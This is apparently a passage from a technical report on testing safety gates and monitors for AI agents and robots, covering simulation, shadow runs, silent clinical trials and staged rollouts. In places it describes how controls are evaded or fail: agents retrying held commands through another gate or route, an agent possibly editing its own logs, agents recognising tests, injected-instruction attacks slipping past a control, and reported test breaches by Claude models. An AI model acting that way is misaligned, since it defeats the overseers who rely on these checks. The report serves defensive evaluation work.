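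Littlewood and colleagues prove that when a developer has no reason to prefer one method over another, it is best to use all of them and divide the effort as evenly as possible. With five rounds of testing and three methods, two rounds each of two methods and one of the third is better than three rounds of one method and one each of the others. The proof requires the methods to be equally good, both when used once and when repeated. If one method is much better, using it twice may be more effective than combining it with a poor one, even if the two methods find different faults.

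A stage that finds many faults may still do little for safety if each would cause a failure only once in a decade. Littlewood and colleagues therefore repeat their analysis, weighting each fault by how often it would make the program fail, and reach the same conclusions about diversity. That weighting requires an estimate of how often production will trigger each fault, which laboratory testers rarely have.

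For the database gate, a second batch of planted commands from the same testers mostly repeats the first. A new stage adds the most when it changes whatever kept faults hidden in the previous one, such as the source of the commands or the equipment that runs them. The company can measure the overlap by planting the same twenty faults before each stage and recording which ones each stage finds. Totals don't show the overlap, because two stages that each find sixteen faults could together miss anywhere from zero to four.

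## What do simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests add before live use?

Before a control goes live, engineers can test it in a simulation and then replace parts of the simulation with real software and devices. Singh and colleagues order these tests by the assumption each one removes.

| Stage | What becomes real | What stays modelled | Faults that first become visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Nothing physical, but each action now changes what the control meets next | The devices, the surroundings and often the control's own software | Harmful sequences of permitted actions, endless retries |
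| Software-in-the-loop | The production code, settings and message formats | The devices and surroundings | Mismatched interfaces, wrong settings, test traffic that leaks onto a real network |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The controller, cables, drivers and relays, with their timing | The rest of the machine, its surroundings and the people nearby | Missed deadlines, overloaded processors, bad responses to lost power or a lost sensor |

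In another invented example, a warehouse robot has an arm on a wheeled base, and a safety gate checks every movement command before the motors receive it. The gate allows any movement of up to 20 cm and passes every laboratory test of single movements. In a simulation, the robot can make ten such movements in a row and hit a worker two metres away. Simulation also takes little computing time and puts nobody at risk. The full set of experiments in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* took about four and a half hours on one desktop computer.

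A simulation often contains a simplified stand-in for the gate. In software-in-the-loop testing, engineers run the program that will go on the robot. They may find that the route planner sends speeds in centimetres per second to a gate that uses metres per second. This stage can also expose faults like the misnamed configuration field that left 67 of the checks in Wu's study empty, provided that the testers load the production configuration and plant violations.

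Tests at this stage still provide only weak evidence about timing. A desktop computer doesn't slow down from heat the way a small onboard processor does, and it schedules programs differently. Singh and colleagues add that badly synchronized simulators can create pauses or put events in the wrong order, so a timing fault might come from the test equipment.

### A hardware-in-the-loop test, step by step

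For the warehouse robot's safety gate, a hardware-in-the-loop test might go as follows.

1. Engineers put the robot's own controller on a bench, with the production gate software, the real network and the real safety relay, a switch that cuts power to the motors. They leave the motors out, or let one move only inside a guarded cell. (Singh and colleagues describe a similar set-up, in which a real gripper holds a contained load while the warehouse around it is a model.)
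2. A second computer simulates the robot's body, the warehouse and the people in it. Every millisecond, it calculates the new state and sends the controller the signals that the sensors would have produced. Because real devices don't wait, it has to finish each step within a millisecond of real time. If it falls behind, the engineers discard the run.
3. They record a normal run, with a timestamp for every command, verdict and movement of the relay.
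4. They inject faults while the simulated robot is moving. They disconnect the laser scanner, then reconnect it and make it repeat its last reading, which is harder to detect because data keep arriving. They delay messages by 50, 100 and 200 ms. They cut power to the gate's computer for half a second.
5. For each fault, they record how long the relay took to open, how far the simulated robot travelled and how close it came to a person.
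6. They remove the fault and watch the recovery. A command that waited in a queue during the power cut might run as soon as power returns, although the worker has since stepped into the aisle.

Once the gate handles single faults, the engineers can move on to small combinations of them.

In the sixth step, which is easy to leave out, Singh and colleagues want engineers to inject old commands and confirm that recovery doesn't silently restore a permission that should have lapsed. They also warn against sending an emergency stop through the same message queue as everything else, because a blocked queue would block the stop too.

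A test like this needs a definition of a good response. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose several measures for robots in *EmbodiedGovBench*. When a sensor degrades or delays grow, testers can measure how long the system takes to detect the problem and how often it continues as if nothing had changed. They can also measure the time between when the system should have asked for help and when a human regains control. A robot can score badly on these measures even when it completes its task.

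### A deadline missed only on the device

Suppose the robot's drive controller needs a verdict on each command within 100 ms. In simulation the gate takes 40 ms, so it passes. On the robot, sensor data spend 30 ms on the bus, the shared cable between devices, and then wait 40 ms in a queue behind camera images. The gate then takes its usual 40 ms, so the verdict arrives after 110 ms, which is 10 ms too late.

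The simulation missed this because it advanced in fixed steps and waited for the gate before taking the next one, so the simulated robot stood still while the gate was computing. Even a gate that took 400 ms would have stopped it in time.

What happens next depends on how the controller treats a late verdict:

- If the arrangement fails open, the controller runs the command at 100 ms and discards the verdict that arrives 10 ms later. The gate now stops nothing, so its miss rate is 100% whatever the laboratory measured. Its log would look excellent, with the right verdict beside every command.
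- If the arrangement fails closed, the controller halts the robot whenever a verdict is late. Every verdict is late, so the robot never moves. Someone will notice within seconds, and may be tempted to switch the gate off.

A short test on the real device reveals a constant delay, but occasional long delays are harder to catch. Suppose 19 verdicts in 20 arrive after 60 ms and the other one after 110 ms. The average of 62.5 ms looks safe, but at ten commands a second, the gate misses a deadline every two seconds. The robot then keeps jerking to a halt if the gate fails closed, or runs 5% of commands unchecked if it fails open. The bus is probably busiest when the sensors send the most data, which may well be when people are close, so the unchecked commands could be concentrated where the gate matters most. Singh and colleagues therefore ask for the whole distribution of delays and missed deadlines,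 measured end to end under realistic load.

A late verdict also uses up floor space. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives a simple rule for the distance a robot needs to stop:

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m,

where v is the speed, τ the delay before braking starts, a the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.95 m. Another 70 ms of delay raises this to 1.03 m. A gate that still used the delay from the simulation would approve a movement with exactly one metre of clear floor. The margin would absorb the difference, but the engineers presumably wanted it for something else.

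Failing closed also has physical risks. A robot that freezes while handing someone a heavy box, or in the path of a forklift, can cause an accident. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* describes a governance layer that fails closed by default and concedes that this may cause failures when time is short.

### Two simulation studies

Two 2026 studies, by largely the same researchers, tested governance controls for robots in simulation. Neither used a real robot.

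*Harnessing Embodied Agents* used a simulated arm on a simulated wheeled base to compare a full governance layer, which keeps watching during an action, with five alternatives. Two of these were modelled on published filters that check an action only before it starts. The researchers ran 1,000 trials per method, 200 for each of five random seeds. In half of the trials, the agent attempted something it had no authority to do, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the other half, the researchers injected a violation after a permitted action had begun, such as the arm pressing too hard or a person coming too close.

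The full layer and both filters each blocked 96.2% of the unauthorized actions. The full layer also detected 61.3% of the violations that began during an action, while the filters detected none because they had stopped checking by then. Unsafe actions continued in 22.2% of cases under the full layer and in all cases under the filters.

The 61.3% figure mostly reflects the researchers' own settings, so it is not evidence of how well such a layer would detect violations on a real robot. In four simulated environments, they set the probability that the watching component notices a violation to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, for a mean of 0.6. They acknowledge the concern and repeated the test with one setting for all environments, which they raised from 0 to 1. Detection rose from 0% to 96.4%. This shows how much a better detector would help, but no sensor data support any of the settings. The layer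 also made no false rejections, which the study attributes to the clear distinction between permitted and forbidden actions in the simulation.

The study's timing figures have the problem described above. The gate's checks took an average of 0.47 microseconds in a Python simulation. The study estimates that the messaging software on a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds per call, roughly 200 to 1,000 times as long as the checks. It concludes that this is still far below the 1 to 10 milliseconds of a typical robot arm's control loop. But a single 500-microsecond call would take up half of the shortest loop, and only a test on real devices can show how often calls take longer than that.

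*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of handling upgrades to a simulated arm that could grasp, align and place objects. The arm received new versions of these three skills over six rounds, which the researchers repeated with 15 random seeds. Some versions had deliberate faults, such as demanding extra permissions or removing the means of rolling back. One system ignored all upgrades, and another installed each one immediately. The third put each upgrade through compatibility checks, an isolated test and a shadow step, in which the new version ran beside the old one without controlling the arm. It then activated the upgrade under monitoring, with rollback available.

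| Final round | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Staged upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The staged process prevented every unsafe activation, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference (p = 0.003). But staged upgrades raised task success by only 1.9 points, about a quarter of the 7.4-point gain from immediate upgrades, which seems inconsistent with the paper's claim that staging preserves most of the benefit. Success rates varied a lot between seeds, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. In one experiment, the compatibility checks stopped 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 good ones. In another, with three sets of deployment rules, the process caught every faulty upgrade but seems to have rejected between 54% and 64% of the good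 ones. The paper labels that figure a false-accept rate, but its explanation only makes sense if the figure counts rejected good upgrades.

Forty percent of the regressions found in either the isolated test or the shadow step appeared only in the shadow step. Unstable retrying, for example, never appeared in the isolated test. The supposedly live inputs also came from a simulator, so this is evidence that a second, different simulated test finds more faults, but only weak evidence about real traffic. Rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts after the researchers disturbed the sensors, the movements or the mix of objects. The success rate may be lower on a real robot, because a simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, while a real arm may be holding something fragile.

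Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that they built the faulty upgrades to violate the same four properties their checks measure. They describe the experiment as using five seeds and eight rounds, but report results for 15 seeds and six rounds. The contrast between zero and 60% probably holds despite these problems, because the system with immediate upgrades had no way to reject anything, but the exact rates deserve little weight.

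### The counterpart for digital agents

Like the robot's bench test, a test of the database gate on a real server with artificial traffic keeps everything real except the data and the consequences. The company would include the production judge and review queue, and fill the database with invented customers. The agent should have the same tools, account permissions and network rules as in production. Extra permissions would hide access errors, and missing ones could hide a route around the gate.

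Such a test can reveal that the agent reaches the database through the command shell, or that the gate times out at 10,000 commands a day. But the test data are still simulated. A deletion may finish within a second with 1,000 invented customers but run for minutes with four million real ones, while other programs keep changing the records. Stand-ins for outside services are also a weak point, because an imitation payment service tends to answer promptly and correctly.

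Singh and colleagues discuss an example in which an agent completes most of its tasks on copies of websites and with simulated tools. Under their weakest-link rule, this result gives no support to the claim that the agent is safe to use with real accounts, because nobody has tested whether the permission gates can contain an agent that holds real authority. The result supports only the narrower claim that the agent can complete those tasks with those tools.

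The test environment's isolation is itself a control that can fail. Production tools come with production settings, so a password someone forgot to remove or an open network route can let a test agent act on real systems. Anthropic disclosed failures of this kind in July 2026, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

The company can test the isolation like any other control. Before the agent starts, an engineer inside the environment tries to reach the production database and an outside website, and confirms that both attempts fail. The engineer can also plant a fake password that raises an alarm if anything uses it. The company should keep the logs outside the environment. Singh and colleagues point out that damage to the test equipment or its records can make a system look safer than it is, and an agent could cause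 such damage by editing its own log, even if it never reached a real system.

Stronger isolation makes the test less realistic. If the company blocks all internet access, the agent can't download software packages as it would in ordinary work, so the testers learn little about commands that depend on those packages. The missing connection may also help the agent recognize that it is being tested.

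### Errors in the model and missing faults

Using real hardware on the test bench doesn't correct errors in the parts that engineers still simulate. In Or's example, the robot brakes at 1.6 m/s². Suppose the simulator uses that figure, but worn wheels on a dusty floor allow only 1.0 m/s². The robot then needs 1.22 m to stop instead of 0.95 m. The bench test would still give 0.95 m, however often engineers repeated it. They can find the error by measuring the robot's braking on the real floor.

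Singh and colleagues describe a broader check, SIMPLER, which runs the same robot policies on matching real and simulated tasks and compares the results. If the policies rank in the same order in both, developers have some reason to trust the simulator for choosing between policies on those tasks. This doesn't show that a robot is safe around people, because the tasks don't include contact with them. Simulators that generate the world with a neural network need particular care. Cosmos, for example, can produce convincing images of objects touching but get the physics of the contact wrong.

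A simulation also contains only the faults that someone put into it. Singh and colleagues give the example of a self-driving test programme that varies the weather extensively but never combines a hidden pedestrian with delayed braking. It can run for millions of simulated kilometres without meeting that failure. Similarly, engineers testing the robot's safety gate can disconnect the scanner, delay the messages and cut the power, but they won't learn what happens when a cleaner hangs a jacket over the scanner unless one of them has thought of that case or read about it in an incident report.

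## What does a shadow deployment show, and what can it not show?

A shadow deployment runs the new control on live inputs instead of simulated ones. Only the existing control's decisions take effect, so the new control's mistakes can't block work or allow anything the existing control would block.

Suppose the company has rewritten its database gate and wants to try the new version in shadow. It would work like this:

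1. The system copies each command the agent writes, with everything the live gate receives about it, and sends the copy to the new gate.
2. The new gate decides immediately, while the database is in the same state as it is for the live gate. It logs its verdict, its score and the time it took.
3. The system ignores that verdict. Only the old gate decides whether the command runs.
4. Engineers compare the two gates' verdicts at the end of the day.
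5. People judge the commands on which the gates disagreed, without knowing which gate held which command.

In step 2, nothing waits for the new gate's verdict, so a slow verdict does no harm during the shadow deployment. The engineers should therefore count any verdict that would have missed the live deadline as a failure.

One day's results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | New gate allows | New gate holds |
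|---|---|---|
| Old gate allows | 9,867 | 15 |
| Old gate holds | 43 | 75 |

People have 58 disagreements to judge. Suppose they find one bad command among the 15 that only the new gate held, and two among the 43 that only the old gate held. The new gate then misses one more bad command a day than the old one and holds 27 fewer good ones. The company can work this out without labelling the other 9,942 commands, because both gates treated them alike. But this gives only the difference between the gates. Any bad commands that both gates allowed are among the 9,867 that nobody checked, so the company still doesn't know either gate's miss rate.

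The gates agreed on 99.42% of commands, but a new gate that allowed everything would agree with the old gate on 98.82%, because the old gate holds only 118 commands in 10,000.

### Shadow runs and replays

Engineers can also record inputs and replay them through the new control later. This lets them run exactly the same commands again after fixing a fault. But the environment has changed since the recording. If the new control counts the rows that a recorded deletion would remove, it may find none because the original deletion already removed them.

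Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, describe a replay platform at Meta that tests changes to the company's recommendation software. It replays a sample of between one in 14,800 and one in 100,000 user requests, usually from the last one to four hours. The old and new versions receive the same requests, so an unusually heavy request can't skew the comparison. The replay preserves what each request contained, but not how many requests arrived together or how one led to another within a user's session. A shadow run keeps the real arrival times and sessions, but engineers can't repeat it.

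### Silent trials in medicine

Medical researchers call a shadow deployment a silent trial. The AI tool processes current patients' data, but the clinicians treating them don't see its output.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, ran a shadow deployment in a Boston health system. Their tool uses a language model to search clinicians' notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. It labels each side effect with its severity, whether the clinician blamed the treatment, and how certain the clinician was. In a first test on 263 stored notes, the tool's F1 score for current side effects was 0.92 or 0.93 out of 1 on each of the three labels. The researchers then ran it silently for three months on 884 new notes. Its F1 score across the three labels fell to 0.72 for current side effects and was 0.79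 for past ones.

The researchers compared the tool's output with human review of all 884 notes, so the scores account for side effects that the tool missed. They think performance fell because the new notes used different templates and covered a wider range of cases, but they didn't test those explanations separately.

An older silent trial did find why its model failed. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (*The silent trial*, 2022) had built a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original collection but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, on 523 kidneys in the silent trial. The model flagged every one of those kidneys as needing surgery.

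The main problem was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had a different mix of left and right kidneys, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Saving the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model raised it to 0.85. After retraining, the model reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial on 711 kidneys.

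Hiding the predictions from surgeons also protected the evidence in that trial. The trial checked the prediction for each kidney against whether the child eventually had surgery. If surgeons had seen the predictions, they might have operated on more of the flagged children, which would have made the model look more accurate than it was. Running the database gate in shadow has a similar advantage. When the new gate would have held a command that the old one allowed, the command still runs, and the company can see whether it does any damage. Once the new gate is in force, the company can no longer see what the commands it stops would have done.

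The size of the drop varies too much to predict. *From prediction to practice* (2026) describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. In a silent test over 13 months and 5,882 appointments, its AUROC was 0.61, down from 0.65 in validation.

Methods also vary. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found inconsistent terminology and reporting and no formal guidance. A project called CANAIRI is developing such guidance, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory for medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

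### Nobody reacts to a decision without effect

A silent deployment can't show what people will do with a tool's output. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) makes this point about software that helps pathologists. A silent deployment can test how accurate and fast the software is, whether it works with the hospital's data, and how it fails, but can't directly show whether it reduces anyone's workload.

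Gallifant and colleagues therefore ran a separate randomized study, in which 17 research staff labelled notes with and without the tool's suggestions. With the suggestions, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and staff got all six current severity grades right on 25.9% of notes, up from 19.4%. Agreement between staff rose much more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other.

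Agreement can rise this much more than accuracy if people adopt the tool's suggestions whether or not the suggestions are right. Gallifant and colleagues think staff probably did anchor on the suggestions, and warn that reviewers might become complacent. Their study wasn't designed to separate useful consistency from shared mistakes. That difference is crucial for a governance control that relies on human reviewers, but a shadow run provides no evidence about it.

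Agents also react to controls. Suppose the old database gate allows a command that the new one would have held. The command runs, the agent writes ten more that build on it, and the new gate marks those for holding too, so the shadow log contains eleven holds. If the new gate had been enforcing its decisions, the agent might have stopped after the first hold, rewritten the command twenty times until one version got through, or tried to reach the database by another route. The number of holds in a shadow log can therefore be higher or lower than it would be under enforcement. The first disagreement in each session is the most reliable, because everything after it depends on what the old gate allowed.

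### Agreement with a flawed baseline

*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) reports a shadow run of Nous, a control for AI agents that combines fixed rules with a language model as judge. Nous ran beside an existing rule-based system for more than 11 days, and the two agreed on 99.47% of the 30,204 calls Nous checked. Nous detected 157 harmful calls (by the developer's count) that the existing system had allowed, and it wrongly blocked four acceptable ones. Nous then became the main control, and Zhang and Jiang saw no regressions afterwards.

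The 157 extra detections and four wrong blocks total 161 calls, which is all of the 0.53% disagreement. So Nous apparently allowed nothing that the old rules blocked, which is useful to know before replacing them. The agreement rate is hard to interpret because the account of the run doesn't include how many calls the old rules blocked. If they blocked only a few, a gate that blocked nothing would have agreed with them about as often.

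The evidence for the 157 detections is weaker than it looks because Zhang, who developed the system, reviewed only a sample of them and knew that Nous had blocked each one. Most were ambiguous cases in which an agent read some data and then sent it somewhere, including all four wrong blocks. Whether a block was right depended on whether the company trusted the recipient, and a developer who knew about the block might be more likely to see a threat. Zhang and Jiang acknowledge the risk of bias and treat the results as observations about individual cases. An independent reviewer could have judged the same calls, mixed with some that Nous had allowed, without seeing the verdicts.

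A bigger problem is that the review covered only disagreements, so it left out the roughly 30,000 calls on which the systems agreed. Laboratory results give some reason to worry about these calls. Nous caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm, but Zhang and Jiang had derived many of Nous's rules from patterns in that benchmark. On AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads, Nous stopped only 4 of 27 attacks, while an ordinary language model with a simple prompt identified 16. Nous couldn't reliably catch payments of plausible amounts to an attacker's account. If both Nous and the old rules had missed such a payment during the shadow run, the log would have recorded it as an agreement.

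Random checks rarely find misses of this kind. In the invented results for the database gate, one of the 9,867 commands that both gates allowed is bad. People would have to label about 30,000 commands chosen at random, or three days' worth, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such command. It would be better to focus on commands that scored just below the threshold, but that would miss bad commands that the judge gave a low score.

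The engineers can also plant bad commands among the copies sent to the new gate. This is safe in a shadow run because the copies never reach the database. The engineers can then measure the gate's miss rate, with real traffic and production settings, for the kinds of attack that someone has thought of.

### A detector that never fired

Wu's earlier study of a personal-assistant system found that people discovered most silent failures by reading the output. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu describes an automated observer for the same system that raised no alarms during a shadow run. The observer looks for errors that a model has turned into plausible false content. It first applies five text checks based on past incidents, such as a search for error codes in a news digest. If a check fires, a language model reads the text and must quote evidence for any problem it reports. The software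 discards quotations that don't appear in the text, and drops the report if none remain.

Wu tested the five text checks offline on 14 examples. The checks caught all six examples of known failures, raised no false alarms on four legitimate texts, and caught none of four new kinds of failure. With only four legitimate texts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 53% (the 95% upper bound).

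The first live run exposed a false alarm that would have recurred every day. A check for repeated filler text fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared. Wu fixed the check that day and reran the offline test. The scores were exactly the same as before, so the offline test could not distinguish the faulty version from the repaired one.

The official shadow period then ran from 30 June to 25 July 2026, 26 days without an alarm. Before looking at the data, Wu had fixed three rules for promotion, all of which the observer had to meet:

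- No systematic false alarm remains unfixed.
- The observer has made at least one confirmed detection, or the shadow period contains no alarms.
- A day without alarms costs almost nothing in calls to the language model.

The observer qualified under the second half of the second rule. Setting the rules early prevented Wu from adjusting them to suit the results, but it didn't make them hard to meet. A detector that could never fire would meet all three, because it would raise no false alarms, produce a clean record and never call the language model.

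Wu argues that promoting a detector that has raised no alarms adds no noise, that waiting indefinitely for a detection would also be a bias, and that engineers can reverse the promotion by changing one setting. This argument is reasonable for the observer, because its alarms only lower a quality score and notify a person, but it would be a poor reason to replace a working database gate with one that had never caught anything.

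The clean record also covered less text than it seemed to. An audit on 28 September found that, ever since the observer was installed, it had read only the last of a day's sections when a source ran more than once that day. It had therefore missed some of the text it was supposed to check on those 26 days.

#### The switch that did nothing

Before the promotion, Wu checked the switch from shadow to enforcing mode and found that it didn't work. The program that launched the observer never loaded the file containing the setting, so changing the setting to "on" would have left the observer in shadow mode indefinitely. Wu also found that the observer's automated tests had been writing invented failures into its production history about three times a day for about two months.

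After those repairs, the observer went into enforcing mode, and an audit on the first day found that it still had no effect. The software added the observer's verdicts to the day's list of problems only after preparing the input for the quality score, so the verdicts couldn't affect the score, although the daily report stated that they did.

A shadow run can't reveal either fault, because in shadow mode a verdict is supposed to have no effect. Engineers have to test the enforcing path separately. To test the new database gate, they could send a harmless command that it should hold, then confirm that the database doesn't run the command and that the reviewer receives it.

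#### Twelve quiet days

Wu planned to measure the observer's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, over 14 days in enforcing mode. The analysis rules excluded the first day because its record lacked the field showing the mode, and the computer was off on the last. The observer raised no alarms on the other 12 days, so its precision was 0/0, which is undefined. Wu had promised in advance to treat a period without alarms as an absence of evidence, and did so rather than report no false alarms or 100% precision. By 5 October there were another 56 records from enforcing mode, also without an alarm.

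On 18 August, nine days after the study's cutoff, the owner read a nightly digest and noticed two false credibility labels. The model had invented a category of source and had promoted a social-media source to a more reliable category than it deserved. None of the five checks could detect either error, so the record would have shown no failure that night if the owner hadn't read the digest. Wu added a sixth check that day.

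As in Wu's earlier study, the system's own operators labelled the cases, so the numbers are weak evidence of how other detectors would perform. The faults in the switch and the scoring are more informative, because they don't depend on anyone's labels and could occur in any control with a shadow mode.

### When a test harms production

A shadow control may query the live database, call a model provider and write to shared logs, and ignoring its verdict doesn't undo these actions. Nadgowda and colleagues show how much harm such side effects can do. On Meta's platform, the software under test serves no users itself, but some of its calls reach services that do.

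In one incident, a shared ranking service had a fault that ordinary traffic rarely triggered. When a request timed out, the service cancelled it but left one of its tasks running, and that task could crash the server. An experiment replayed requests with different timing, so requests that had originally finished could now time out. The service's servers crashed and restarted repeatedly. Engineers soon noticed the crashes but at first couldn't tell which experiment was causing them.

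In another incident, the software under test sent data in the wrong shape to a shared prediction service, and the servers that received it couldn't serve requests again until they restarted. A single bad request can disable a server, so an experiment's share of traffic is a poor measure of the damage it can do.

Other effects were less visible. Replaying requests for an outdated model made it look as if it were still in use, which delayed its removal. Replayed requests can also appear in the figures engineers use to monitor a service or adjust its capacity.

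Meta now uses three safeguards. Where it can afford a copy of a shared service, it sends experimental calls to the copy. Over 90 days, servers in the copies of the ranking service crashed or exited abnormally more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the servers that handle users' requests. Many were repeats of the same crash, so there were far fewer distinct faults. Where a service is too expensive to copy, Meta can limit an experiment to a small group of its servers. Meta also monitors the shared services automatically and stops an experiment if problems persist. Over three months, this monitoring cancelled about 5% of the experiments on one service.

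The monitors typically took one or two minutes to stop an experiment after first detecting a problem, which is too slow to prevent damage from a single bad request. Nadgowda and colleagues recorded no further cost from the targeted faults during 81 days with all three safeguards in place, although the faults continued. They don't claim the safeguards made faults less common, and their evidence is the company's own account, without a comparison group.

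These were tests of recommendation software, but a governance control in shadow can do similar harm through its own calls. Suppose the old and new database gates use the same provider's model under one request limit. Running the new gate in shadow roughly doubles the requests. When the company reaches the limit, the live judge starts to time out, and if the live gate fails open, bad commands run. To avoid such harm, the company could give the shadow gate a separate request allowance and a read-only copy of the database, label its log entries, and switch it off automatically if the live gate slows down.

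## What does limited production catch, and why can a staged rollout still miss a fault?

After the shadow run, the company might move its new database gate to limited production, where it controls one team's commands while the old gate still controls everyone else's. Wrongly holding a command now stops someone's work, and wrongly allowing one changes the database.

### Ways to bound the exposure

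A company can draw the boundary in several ways, and each leaves something untested.

| Bound | Example for the database gate | What the trial can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The new gate decides only for the sales team | Errors on requests that only other teams make |
| Regions | It protects only the smallest of four regional databases | Faults that appear under heavy load |
| Kinds of action | It decides only on commands that change a single record | Errors on bulk changes |
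| Permissions | The agent can edit records but can't delete them | Errors on deletions |
| Reversibility | It decides only on commands that the company can undo within an hour | Errors on anything permanent |

A bound on users limits how many people a fault affects, but not how much damage one action does. One member of the sales team could still ask for something that leads the agent to empty the customer table. So the company would probably combine bounds, for example by starting with only the sales team and allowing only commands that the company can undo.

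Assigning commands to the new gate at random is a poor way to limit the trial, because an agent may retry a held command and reach the old gate. If each command has a 5% chance of going to the new gate, a retry has a 95% chance of going to the old one, which may allow it. If the engineers assign whole teams instead, a retry goes to the same gate as the original command.

The company can also limit the new gate's authority. For a few weeks, a command could run only if both gates allow it, so the new gate couldn't let through anything the old gate would have held. On the figures from the invented shadow run, the two gates together would hold 133 commands a day, 15 more than the old gate alone. But this arrangement doesn't test the 43 commands a day that the new gate would release and the old one holds, two of which were bad.

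### Blocked work, appeals and workarounds

A shadow log counts every false alarm equally. Once holds take effect, the company can see that one false alarm delayed an employee by ten minutes and another delayed the monthly accounts by a day.

People whose commands the gate has held will also appeal if they can. Each successful appeal identifies a false alarm without anyone having to label a sample. But appeals undercount false alarms, because some people give up instead of complaining, and appeals don't reveal misses.

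Others will look for a way around the gate. An employee might split one large deletion into forty small ones, or ask a colleague whose team still uses the old gate to run it. The second route exists only because the trial is limited. It will disappear in full production, and the same employee may then look for a database password instead. Engineers can look for these workarounds by checking whether a change that the gate held reached the database by another route later that day.

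Limited production also gives reviewers real commands to check, although a small trial can understate their workload. The new gate would hold 90 commands a day in full production. If it handles a tenth of the traffic and the trial has its own reviewer, that person sees about nine a day and will probably read them more carefully than someone who has to review 90.

### A proposed sequence

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose four phases for introducing VeriWeave Govern, their control that requires fresh evidence for each authorization:

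1. Observe. The system logs the agent's actions in a standard form and blocks nothing.
2. Shadow. The control computes verdicts without enforcing them, and reviewers examine those that differ from existing practice.
3. Selective enforcement. The control allows or denies a few well-understood kinds of action by itself, and ambiguous kinds go to a person.
4. Broad enforcement. The company adds further kinds of action once it understands how decisions will change, how much review they will create and how it will handle incidents.

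They offer this as a "practical sequence," but their experiments measured the control's decisions and did not test the effect of introducing it in phases.

One of those experiments shows why review load should limit the pace. Two people independently judged 150 constructed cases from public administration, company IT and data governance, and agreed that the control should allow 80. The control allowed 50 of those and sent the other 30 to review. It allowed nothing that the two people would have stopped, but more than a third of the acceptable actions would have needed a reviewer's time. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that under such a load, teams may bypass the gate or approve actions mechanically, which fits the evidence on tired reviewers. They want companies to track unnecessary reviews, waiting times and recurring reasons for escalation.

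### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google uses a system called Service Control to check that each request to its cloud services comes from an authorized caller that is within its quota. This is a governance control, though not one specific to AI. In June 2025, it caused a worldwide outage after a region-by-region release had shown no problem. Google's incident report, copied in full by its customer Ventrata in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), explains how.

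On 29 May, engineers added code for extra quota checks and released it one region at a time. The faulty part of that code could run only after a certain change to the policy data. Nobody made such a change during the release, so every region appeared healthy.

At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, an update inserted a policy with some blank fields. Google's databases copied the policy around the world within seconds because quotas apply globally. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, ran the faulty new code and crashed repeatedly.

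Engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code had an off switch, which they had ready after about 25 minutes and finished applying within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on, and one region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare among the companies affected.

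By 12 June the new code was live in every region, but none of the enormous volume of ordinary traffic had run the faulty part. Traffic tests only the code it causes to run. Engineers can measure this by counting how often each new branch runs at each stage of the rollout. Here the count for the faulty branch would have been zero everywhere, which was a reason not to treat the quiet rollout as a good sign.

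Google says its engineers would have caught the problem in staging if they had put the new code behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on gradually, starting with internal projects. That seems right only if a relevant policy with blank fields was present during the gradual rollout. If they had finished the rollout before 12 June, the policy update would still have crashed every region. Google also promised to spread policy data gradually, even when there is a business reason to spread it instantly. That looks like the stronger fix, because the first region would crash and engineers could stop the update there, even if nobody had thought about blank fields.

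Google also promised to make Service Control fail open. That is reasonable for a quota, since an outage does far more harm than letting some customers exceed their limits for an hour. But the database gate protects records that the company may be unable to recover, so making it fail open could be a serious mistake.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, and its firewall inspects requests and blocks malicious ones. Cloudflare (2025) describes an outage that began with a security fix. To protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, engineers were increasing the amount of each request the firewall could hold in memory from 128 KB to 1 MB.

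They released the increase gradually, which let them notice partway through that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. The tool evaluated new rules before their public release and, like a shadow deployment, had no effect on customers' traffic. So the engineers turned it off, using a different system that sends settings to every server within seconds.

To turn it off, they used a killswitch for disabling firewall rules. The killswitch had worked in several earlier incidents, and the engineers followed the standard procedure. But nobody had used it on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then failed when it tried to read the results the rule would have produced. The bug had been there for years. For about 25 minutes, nearly every request to the affected websites returned an error. Those websites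 accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

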